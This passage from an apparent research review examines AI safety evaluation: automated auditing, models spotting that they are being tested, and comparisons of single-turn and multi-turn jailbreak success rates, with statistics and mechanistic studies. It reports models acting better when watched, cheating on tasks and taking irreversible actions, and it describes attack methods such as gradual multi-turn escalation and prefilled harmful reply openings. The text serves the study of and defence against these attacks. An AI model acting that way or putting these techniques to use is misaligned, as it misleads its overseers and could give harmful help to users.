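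Anthropic has used the tool in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic advises against reading much into the absolute scores, because many seed instructions don't try to provoke the behaviour that a given scale measures. Comparisons between models are more informative.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026), the most systematic use of Petri so far, tests whether models follow their developers' own rules. It split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable tenets. Petri's auditor then put pressure on the target model in conversations of up to 30 turns, and the researchers checked suspected violations against the constitution's text. They did the same with 197 tenets from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

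Newer models did much better. The violation rate on Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's rules, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. If each tenet got one conversation, 2.0% is about four violations, so small differences between recent models mean little. The remaining failures included inventing precise figures, taking irreversible actions, and, when a company had given the model a persona, mishandling users' questions about whether they were talking to an AI.

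The researchers can't tell whether the improvement came from training on the rules, from better training in general, or from newer models recognizing that they were being tested. Single-turn tests are still needed alongside long conversations. Petri misses some failures in single replies, so the researchers also ran a separate search for them.

### How automated tests go wrong

Reading a sample of the logs will reveal most of the common faults.

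| Fault | Sign in the log | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The tester drifts from its goal | The conversation moves to another subject or never reaches the request | The target looks safe on a goal that the test didn't pursue |
| The tester refuses to play its part | A refusal appears where the user's message should be | A harmless exchange counts in the target's favour |
| The tester repeats itself | It sends nearly the same request after every refusal | Extra turns add cost but little information |
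| The tester confuses its role | The "user" answers questions or offers help | The conversation tests nothing |
| The target recognizes the test | Its reasoning mentions an evaluation, or there is no sign at all | The target may behave better than it does in ordinary use |

Refusals are a particular problem when the tester is a well-aligned model. Singhania and colleagues found that Llama and Claude models would not write adversarial messages, so they used models with less safety training. A developer that tests its new model with its previous one could overestimate the new model's safety just because the previous one refuses to attack it.

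Early versions of Petri's auditor also sometimes pressed the target too hard and sometimes gave up after one refusal. In the 2024 study, a version of GPT-3.5 used as a tester, with written instructions but no special training, asked repetitive questions and often changed the subject when the target refused. When Anthropic tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the auditor, the model confused its role with the target's in about 10% of conversations.

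It is harder to detect when a target recognizes the test, because it may do so without stating it. The auditor's writing style can reveal the test. Its messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users' messages did, and contained 5.8 times as many questions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seed instructions and a classifier that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. On Claude models, the two changes together produced a median relative reduction of 47.3% in how often targets stated that they were being tested.

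For a stricter check, an evaluator can show the target one test conversation and one real conversation and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the target chooses the test conversation. A rate of 50% would mean the target couldn't tell them apart. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured rates of 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 1% for GPT-5.5 and 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models could usually tell which conversation was the test when asked to compare the two, but this doesn't prove that they notice a test unprompted.

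Ahlqvist and colleagues then had the auditor draft several versions of each message, improve them using criticism from a copy of the target, and send the most realistic one. The rates rose to 26%, 7%, 6% and 23%. In a separate project, Anthropic gave the auditor system prompts, tools and code from real products. In tests of whether models cheat on tasks, this raised the average from 4.6% to 32.8%.

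When the conversations were more realistic, concerning behaviour increased in three of the four models and decreased in GPT-5.5. Less realistic tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had refused when the original auditor announced a harmful purpose, but sometimes went along when the harm was part of routine work or came up gradually.

However, the auditor drifted further from its instructions as its messages became more natural. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticism took the goal of the test into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had a related problem. When it made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, some targets missed them.

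Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried spending a similar amount of computing on longer tests, with 235 auditor turns spread over several branches instead of 30 in one. The worst branches contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic conversations but were easier to recognize as tests. The researchers recommend extra turns for finding as much bad behaviour as possible, and extra realism if the worry is that a model behaves well only because it is being watched.

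Anthropic suggests trying new seed instructions on older models that misbehave more readily, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to check that the test can provoke misbehavior. If the tester finds no misbehavior in a model with known weaknesses, a clean result on a new model is not much reassurance.

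## Comparing single-turn and multi-turn results fairly

A model's multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) is often higher than its single-turn ASR. This may be because the model handles conversations badly, but multi-turn tests also tend to give the attacker more tries, and they may use different attack goals or criteria for success. A study that Cisco published in May 2026 shows how large the gap can be and how hard it is to explain.

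### Cisco's study of 15 proprietary models

Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 2,006 single prompts each, or 30,090 in total. It also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks over 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The single-turn attack success rate (ASR) is the share of single prompts that succeeded, and the multi-turn ASR is the share of multi-turn attacks that succeeded.

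| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
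| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

SC Media points out that the three Nova models were the only ones that did worse on single messages than in conversations. The models also rank differently on the two tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn ASR of the 15, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn ASR. A buyer choosing between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite would prefer GPT-5.4 based on the single-turn results and Nova 2 Lite based on the multi-turn ones.

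Averaging the two results hides this. Cisco also runs a public leaderboard that averages each model's resistance (100% minus the ASR) to single-turn and multi-turn attacks into one score. Based on the study's figures, Gemini 3 Pro would score 54.3% and Nova Lite 53.8%, although they have opposite weaknesses. GPT-5.4 would score 86.3%, which is in the leaderboard's "Excellent" range, even though almost a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded.

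The study's cleanest comparison is between Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. Turning reasoning on roughly halved its multi-turn ASR, from 88.30% to 43.47%. Nothing else in the set-up changed, so the setting probably caused the drop. A company that turns reasoning off to save time or money may therefore be using a much less safe product than the one it read about.

Some press reports got this result backwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers* said that reasoning made Grok much more vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* had the direction right, as did SC Media. *AIは何度も話しかけると“落ちる” ガードレール突破検証で分かった最も安全なLLM* (田渕, 2026), a Japanese interview with Amy Chang, a co-author of the study, apparently made a similar mistake about Gemini. It gave 73.3% as the share of attacks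 that Gemini resists, but in the study that is the share that succeed. The mistake is easy to make because Cisco's leaderboard shows both rates.

Cisco also sorted the multi-turn attacks into five broad tactics. The average ASR ranged from 20.04% to 29.89% across tactics, but within each tactic the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of tactic. The breakdown by subject is much less reliable because most combinations of model and subject had only five attacks, which limits their ASR to multiples of 20%.

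*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same company, tested eight models with downloadable weights, sending 1,024 single prompts to each. The results were more uniform, with all eight models showing a higher ASR under multi-turn attacks. The average was 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for multi-turn attacks. The paper describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its table gives a range from 1.7 times (Google's Gemma 3 1B) to 8.5 times (Microsoft's Phi-4).

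Chang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's small gap reflects Google's emphasis on safety. That explanation looks weaker after the 2026 study, in which Gemini 3 Pro, another Google model, had the largest increase. Chang and colleagues also cite *The Attacker Moves Second* as evidence about multi-turn attacks, although contestants in that paper submitted their inputs one at a time.

### What else differed between the two tests

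Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the test as well as the model. Changing the threat model, attack method, scoring rule or sampling method can change the rate even when the model stays the same. At least two of these differ between the columns in the Cisco study.

The first difference is in the prompts. Every model faced the same prompt banks, so it's reasonable to compare models within one column. But Cisco doesn't say that its single-turn and multi-turn attacks pursued the same harmful goals. Its researchers deliberately included prompts with a high success rate, and did not aim to match what real users send. If they chose harder goals for one test than for the other, the columns would differ even for a model that handles single messages and conversations equally well.

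The attackers also differ, since only the multi-turn one could adapt. The curated single prompts may have happened to work particularly well against the Nova models, while the adaptive attacker found nothing as effective. Or these models may really be more careful in conversation. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

The success labels are a further source of doubt, because Cisco took them from its existing evaluation data and did not recheck them for the study. It also does not report the mix of human and automatic judging used to produce them. It advises readers to treat the ASR as a rate under its own labelling rules, not as the true rate of harm.

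The study also tested models without the system prompts, content filters and other safeguards that a finished product would have. Chang told Help Net Security that such safeguards reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. That is plausible, but the study doesn't measure the reduction, which may be much larger for some products than for others. Cisco also notes that some cloud providers apply filters that customers cannot switch off, so a low ASR on its leaderboard may partly reflect a filter rather than the model itself.

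Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that tests and protects AI systems, and says that the study's findings are meant to inform such products. The study's conclusion that companies need protection outside the model is also an argument for buying a product like Cisco's. In November 2026, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that AI Defense would use a model from Anthropic, one of the companies whose models did well in the study six months earlier. These commercial interests are a reason for someone without a product to sell to repeat the tests, preferably on newer models, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

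### More turns usually mean more tries

Suppose a harmful prompt succeeds with probability $p$ each time someone sends it in a new chat, and the tries are independent. The probability that all $k$ tries fail is $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

GPT-5.4's single-turn ASR was 2.74%. If every prompt had that same chance of success, five tries would succeed 13% of the time and ten tries 24% of the time. The ten-try figure is very close to the model's multi-turn ASR of 24.68%, even though the calculation involves no conversation. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5, with a single-turn ASR of 2.19%, would reach its multi-turn ASR in a little over five tries, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 18.10%, would reach its multi-turn ASR in between six and seven.

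But the prompts may not all have the same chance. If 2.74% of them succeed every time and the rest never do, the single-turn ASR is still 2.74%, and retrying adds nothing. For $N$ prompts with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_N$, the share that succeed at least once in $k$ tries is, on average,

$$S(k) = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k$$

For a given average $p$, this is highest when all the probabilities are equal and lowest when each is either 0 or 1, because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$. The table shows both extremes and one case between them.

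| Chance of success for each prompt | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.74% for every prompt | 2.7% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| 27.4% for a tenth of the prompts, zero for the rest | 2.7% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| 100% for 2.74% of the prompts, zero for the rest | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Retries could therefore explain nearly all of GPT-5.4's increase or none of it, and we can't tell which from its single-turn ASR. An attacker who rewords the message after each refusal might also exceed the success rate in the top row, because later tries would then be more likely to succeed than the first.

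The number of tries in each of the study's multi-turn attacks is also unclear. Cisco describes an attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt from turn to turn, but the success labels apply to records of individual attacker responses, and there are about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If an attack is a whole attempt with several messages, the retry problem applies in full. If it is closer to a single step in a conversation, the multi-turn ASR is already a rate per message, and the share of conversations with at least one success would be higher than that rate.

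Retries can't explain the Nova results under either reading. Extra tries never lower the chance of at least one success, so something else must have reduced Nova Lite's attack success rate from 63.61% to 28.87%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much retries can matter. They examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which a new attack had an ASR of 89% and the older attack GCG had 31%. The new attack produced 392 replies for each harmful request and succeeded if the most promising one was harmful, while GCG produced only one reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another.

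They then tested repetition themselves by sending 160 supposedly harmful requests to the small version of Llama 2, without any jailbreak technique, and collecting 50 replies to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Chu and colleagues, who wrote those requests, had also allowed about 50 tries on the same model, and reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods and less than 60% for most of the others. The judges were not identical, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent power of some jailbreaks came from the number of tries.

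Llama 2 is an old model, and many of the 160 requests were not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten political requests. Repeating a prompt may help an attacker much less against a current model that refuses more consistently. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that resending the same prompt may increase an attacker's success against the models they tested, but they don't adjust their comparison for this.

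### A fair single-turn control

The calculation suggests what a fair test needs. Write $M_i(k)$ for the probability that a conversation of up to $k$ messages achieves harmful goal $i$, and $S_i(k)$ for the probability that $k$ separate single-message tries achieve the same goal. The effect of having a conversation is then the average of

$$M_i(k) - S_i(k)$$

over the goals. If $k$ differs between the two terms, the result includes the effect of extra tries. If the goals differ, it includes the difference in how hard they are to achieve. A tester therefore has to give the single-turn attacker the same number of tries on the same goals, with the same judge and the same kind of attacker.

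Keeping the attacker the same means letting it adapt in both tests. In the single-turn test, it can do what TAP does, which is to rewrite its message after each reply and send the new version in a fresh chat. The following invented results for 200 goals show how using the same attacker changes the interpretation.

| Set-up | Goals achieved | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 5 | 2.5% |
| The same message in 10 new chats | 12 | 6% |
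| Up to 10 messages, each rewritten after the last reply and sent in a new chat | 30 | 15% |
| Up to 10 messages in one conversation | 44 | 22% |

The middle rows show that repetition accounts for 3.5 of the 19.5 percentage points, rewriting for 9, and the conversation history itself for 7. Reporting only the first and last rows would attribute the whole increase, which is almost ninefold, to conversation. The distinction also matters for repairs, because training on long conversations would be the wrong response if most of the weakness came from persistent rewording.

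Using the same goals also makes the test more precise. Suppose the last two set-ups have 24 successes in common. Then $b = 20$ goals succeeded only in conversation and $c = 6$ only in separate chats. With $n = 200$ goals, the approximate 95% margin for the difference is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \pm 4.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the 7-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the testers had used two unrelated sets of 200 goals and found the same rates, the margin would have been ±7.6 points, and they could not have ruled out zero.

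Testers can reasonably set budgets other than an equal number of tries. The tenth message in a conversation costs more than a single message in a new chat because the model has to reread the history, so a tester interested in the attacker's costs might allow more single messages. A price, like the one FAR.AI gives in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, makes the attacker's budget explicit but doesn't show how much the conversation history adds to it.

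Well-known comparisons usually lack this control. In Scale AI's study, people had half an hour of conversation, while the automated attacks had one turn. In MultiBreak, Song and colleagues matched the harmful goals but compared a single message with scripts of up to six messages.

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, came closer to a fair comparison by presenting the same content either in one message or in several. Some of the conversations that succeeded also worked when condensed into one message and others did not, so a multi-turn success doesn't by itself prove that the model failed because of the turns. On average, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%, a smaller difference than most of those in the Cisco studies.

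The similar averages hid differences between models. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single messages. For GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single message, while a third of the successes worked only as single messages. The experiment used one family of attacks on models that are now old, so we can't assume the 3-point average gap holds for current ones. The design is still useful because a developer can condense each successful conversation into a single message and resend it to see which failures its single-turn tests should have caught.

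Gibbs and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the requests. When they counted only the attacks that a model understood, the average ASRs rose to 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for conversations. A low ASR can therefore mean that a model was too weak to follow the attack, which may partly explain why Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, did comparatively well in conversation.

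Budgets also affect comparisons between multi-turn attacks. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five published attack methods, first with each method's own budget and judge, then with the same limits and judges for all. The ranking changed, and the method that came fourth against GPT-4o under the original settings came first under the shared ones.

### Attacks in one conversation are not independent

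An ASR based on a few hundred attacks is uncertain even if every label is correct. The study's 6,986 multi-turn attacks amount to about 466 per model. If they were independent, the approximate 95% margin on GPT-5.4's multi-turn ASR would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2468 \times 0.7532}{466}} = \pm 3.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

Cisco uses this formula for its own error margins and warns that it may understate the uncertainty. One reason it might is that each conversation contains about 4.8 attacks on average, and these share the same history. A model that has started to help may well continue, so five successes in one conversation are weaker evidence than five in separate conversations.

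Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They multiply the variance by a design effect,

$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the average number of attacks per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks in the same conversation. The margin grows by the square root of $D$. Cisco doesn't report $\rho$, so any value is an assumption. With $\rho = 0.5$,

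$$D = 1+3.8\times 0.5 = 2.9, \qquad 3.9\times\sqrt{2.9} \approx \pm 6.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 466 attacks then carry about as much information as 161 independent ones. The margin would be ±8.6 points if all the attacks in a conversation had the same outcome ($\rho = 1$), and it would stay at ±3.9 if the outcomes were unrelated ($\rho = 0$).

The study's largest findings still hold after this correction. GPT-5.4's multi-turn ASR would lie between about 18% and 31%, far above its single-turn ASR of 2.74% (±0.7 points). The effect of Grok's reasoning setting is 44.8 points (± about 9).

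Smaller differences are not significant once correlation between attacks is taken into account. Claude Opus 4.6 had a multi-turn ASR of 16.20%, 5.0 points higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be ±4.4 points, and one could conclude that the newer model was slightly worse. With $\rho = 0.5$ the margin is ±7.5 points, so the two could easily be equally safe. Eight of the 15 models had multi-turn ASRs between 7.89% and 16.20%, and their exact order means little.

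Testers can avoid guessing $\rho$ by counting success once per conversation, or by publishing the outcome of every attack with a label for its conversation so that others can calculate the correlation. Adding conversations helps more than adding attacks to existing ones. Kaur's calculations of how much a test can establish also assume approximately independent trials, so a developer who applies them to the total number of messages would overstate the evidence.

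These margins cover only chance variation. They don't include errors by the judge, which can be larger.

### Last reply, any reply or whole conversation

In a multi-turn test, the tester must decide what the judge reads and which replies count. Three common choices lead to different results for the tutoring bot, which gave a pupil six hints that together did nearly all the homework.

| What the judge reads | Result for the tutoring bot | Main weakness |
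|---|---|---|
| The last reply | Pass, because it says only that the £15 still has to be added | Misses harmful help in an earlier turn |
| Each reply on its own, with any harmful one counting as a failure | Pass, because each hint is acceptable | Each extra reply is another chance of a false alarm |
| The whole conversation | Fail, because the hints add up to most of the answer | The judge has to assess much more text |

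Judging only the last reply can also make a model look safer the longer a conversation goes on. If the model gives harmful help in turn 3 and refuses to continue in turn 5, the conversation counts as safe, although the user already has the information. Amazon's test in seven languages avoided this by counting a conversation as unsafe if any reply was harmful. But under that rule, each additional reply gives the judge another chance to mark a safe conversation as unsafe by mistake.

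Let $\alpha$ be the true ASR, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and $f$ the share of safe replies that it wrongly marks as harmful. For single replies, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

$$\text{measured ASR} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

When the true rate is low, the second term dominates. With $t = 90\%$ and $f = 2\%$, a model with a true ASR of 0.2% would have a measured ASR of about 2.2%, very close to Claude Opus 4.5's single-turn figure in the Cisco study. The study gives no error rates for its labels, so this example shows only what could happen. Ratios such as GPT-5.4's ninefold increase are especially sensitive to small errors in the single-turn ASR.

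Now suppose the same judge reads each reply in a 10-turn conversation and fails the conversation if it marks any of them as harmful. For a model that never gives a harmful reply, the expected ASR is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{10} = 18\%$$

if the errors are independent. This perfectly safe model would score 2% on a single-turn test and 18% on a multi-turn one. The formula is the same as the one for retries, except that the judge now gets ten chances to make a mistake. In practice the errors will often be related, since a judge that misreads a subject once may misread it again, and the increase would then be smaller.

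A judge's errors can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method. Testers comparing single-turn and multi-turn results should also report them separately for single replies and conversations, using a sample of each labeled by people. Running the judge on harmless conversations of the same length would show how quickly false alarms build up.

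A judge that reads the whole conversation makes one decision instead of ten, but still needs clear instructions about what to assess. A judge that simply looks for harmful text could count the attacker's words against the model, even when the model contributed nothing harmful.

The choice of judge can also change which attack looks strongest. Zhang and colleagues had three judges assess the same attack outputs and counted a success only if all three agreed. Some methods lost much more of their reported ASR than others, enough to change the ranking even before budgets were equalized.

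### Checklist scoring

Judges also need to decide how harmful a reply must be to count. HarmBench counts even incorrect attempts, which is a sensible way to measure whether a model refuses but doesn't show whether the reply would help anyone do harm. To separate the two questions, the judge can mark each item on a checklist of what a useful reply would need to contain, such as complete steps and real details.

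*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) scored the same multi-turn attacks on six models by two standards. Under the lenient standard, an attack succeeded if the replies met at least one critical item on the checklist, and the attack success rate (ASR) was between 97.6% and 100%. Under the strict standard, the replies had to meet every critical item, and the ASR fell to between 66.7% and 78.6%. The difference of up to 33 percentage points comes entirely from the scoring rule. The test used only one goal for each of seven kinds of harm, or 42 combinations of goal and model, so one changed verdict moves the ASR by 2.4 points.

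The lenient standard is also of little use for comparing these six models, because nearly every attack succeeds. Kaur points out that, in general, testers can't learn which model is safer from an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe ones. For example, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both has a high ASR but doesn't help tell them apart. If it instead succeeded 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, testers could distinguish them in a few independent trials.

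If the judge in a multi-turn test applies a strict checklist to each reply separately, a model could provide one required item per turn and never be marked as failing. Testers should therefore apply the checklist to everything the model has contributed to the conversation. For the single-turn control, they should assess each chat the same way and also check whether an attacker could combine partial answers from several chats, since someone who opens ten new chats keeps what they learned in all of them.

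## Why a conversation can succeed where one prompt fails

Extra tries account for some of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn results, but Gibbs and colleagues' comparison showed that some attacks need the conversation. This has five main explanations, and several may apply to the same failure. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, because testing the explanations usually requires access to a model's internals.

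### Too few conversations in safety training

Models may refuse less reliably in long conversations because, judging by the public datasets, most of their refusal training used short ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the general problem mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, so it can understand and answer requests in forms that its safety training never covered.

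They described a second problem, competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a request that sets the first two against the third. A conversation might create the same conflict gradually, since a refusal after five helpful replies is an unusual way to continue the text.

Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts tested, including all 32 based on the developers' own red-teaming. When the researchers altered the part of an attack meant to create the conflict, GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers. These attacks all used single messages, so applying the findings to conversations is an inference. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning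 Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

Microsoft's *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested an automated multi-turn attack on Llama 3 8B and on RR, the hardened version that Scale AI's human testers broke least often. The attack tried each of ten harmful goals 20 times, with up to ten turns per conversation. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 64.2% on the original model and 54.2% on RR. RR's creators had reported an average ASR of 3.8% for single-turn attacks that were not in its training data. RR's training therefore protected it against new single-turn attacks but barely against multi-turn ones. The attacker could go back and retry up to ten times per conversation, which probably raised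 both multi-turn figures.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that merging a conversation into one long message generally didn't bring the refusals back. It should have if the only problem were that models had seen too few turns. The training data may therefore lack requests whose harm depends on earlier text more than it lacks long conversations. If so, adding thousands of long conversations that each end with an obviously harmful request could still leave the gap open.

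### Refusal in the first words of a reply

A model writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token depends on the ones before it. If a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ consists of the tokens $h_1, h_2, h_3$ and so on, its probability is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_2, h_3, \ldots \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose the first token of a harmful reply has a probability of 0.5 and the rest follows it with a probability of 0.8, so the model gives the harmful reply 40% of the time. Safety training can reduce this to 0.4% by lowering the first probability to 0.005 and leaving the second unchanged. The model then looks safe, but if the first token appears, the rest still follows 80% of the time.

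In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took harmful replies to 330 requests and compared, token by token, the probabilities that a model assigned before and after safety training. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Qi and colleagues showed how much a reply's opening words matter by making models without safety training begin their replies with a standard refusal phrase. The most effective phrase reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

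In one test, researchers gave the safety-trained version of Llama 2 the beginning of a harmful reply and let it continue. They then trained the model on 256 "recovery" examples, in which a reply starts harmfully and turns into a refusal, and repeated the test.

| Tokens of the harmful reply supplied | ASR, original model | ASR after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
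| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The original model almost never gave a harmful reply unless the start of the reply was supplied for it. Ordinary training has little chance to teach a model to stop once a harmful reply has begun. People who write example replies don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through a sentence. In reinforcement learning, the model soon learns to open with a refusal, so it rarely gets far enough into a harmful reply to be penalized for continuing.

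The weakness persisted in later models. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that supplying 25 tokens cut refusals on a standard test from nearly 100% to below 10%, even in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing with more text supplied, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. Recovery training helped less as the supplied text grew. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way refused 58.1% of the time on the same test.

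An attacker in an ordinary chat window can't write the start of the model's reply. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShallowDefend* that a conversation can have the same effect, because the attacker can steer it until a cooperative opening is the natural way to begin the next reply. They had models write down a decision to comply or refuse before each reply. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, every reply that followed was safe, even before any extra training. The opening therefore seems to control the rest of the reply in conversations too.

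But each new turn also gives the model another chance to refuse. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues interrupted harmful replies by inserting the hidden marker that normally starts a model's turn. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. Chat software inserts this marker before every reply, so a model that gave a harmful reply in turn 3 ought to refuse in turn 4, at least if the harm is plain by then. Shallow refusal explains why a model rarely stops once it has begun a harmful reply, but not why it begins one in turn 6 after refusing the same request in turn 1.

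### Harm spread over harmless messages

One reason, suggested by the tutoring bot's hints, is that a conversation can be harmful even if no single message is harmful enough to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same problem in conversations about self-harm and violence, where a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something different after earlier signs of distress.

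Researchers have looked for this effect inside models. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, $h$, which it updates at each layer. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses only these numbers, to distinguish harmful from harmless text.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, all of them single-turn. The probes classified over 99% of new single-turn examples correctly. The researchers then took five conversations in which they had jailbroken RR by hand. They kept the final harmful reply word for word and changed only how many of the latest turns came before it. With $k$ turns included, the model read

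$$x_k = (m_{n-k+1}, r_{n-k+1}, \ldots, m_n)$$

followed by the same reply $r_n$. As $k$ increased, the probes tended to classify a smaller share of the reply's tokens as harmful. In four of the five conversations, the share fell sharply as soon as a second turn was included. When the researchers replaced the whole history with a blunt version of the harmful request, the share rose considerably in every case. The reply was identical throughout, so the earlier text must have caused the difference.

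This fits the idea that harmless-looking messages keep a model from treating its own reply as harmful. But five conversations with one family of models are a small sample. The probes were also trained only on single exchanges, so they may have reacted to some other difference between single exchanges and conversations.

A newer study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, looked for a harmfulness direction, which is the average internal representation of harmful inputs minus that of harmless ones:

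$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The product $h \cdot v$ then gives any new input a score. The measure of how well these scores separate harmful from harmless inputs is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This probability would be 50% for a useless direction and 100% for a perfect one.

The separation improved as the attacks went on, especially when the direction came from conversations rather than single messages. It was generally best when the model could read the full history, and usually worse when the history was removed or merged into one message. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by hiding the harm from the model.

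| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Husieva and Alvarez |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B and RR | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B |
| Attacks | 5 conversations conducted by hand | 3 automated methods, with 20 attempts at each goal |
| Text measured | The model's final reply | The end of the user's message |
| Source of the measure | Single exchanges | Single messages and conversations |
| Harm signal as turns are added | Weaker | Clearer |

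Both results could be right. A measure learned from single messages may miss harm that takes a different form in conversation and that a measure learned from conversations would detect. The two studies also measured different parts of the text. Alternatively, as Husieva and Alvarez suggest, the attackers' later messages may just have been more explicit, which would make them easier to separate from harmless messages even if the model understood the conversation no better.

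They also calculated a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, as a rough stand-in for refusal, and found it only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found something similar within single replies. When they asked Gemma 2 9B whether the reply it was continuing was harmful, it correctly identified the harm at least 95% of the time on four tests. Without the question, it almost never refused. Those requests were openly harmful, but if models can also identify the harm in conversations that jailbreak them, innocent-looking messages can't fully explain why those conversations succeed.

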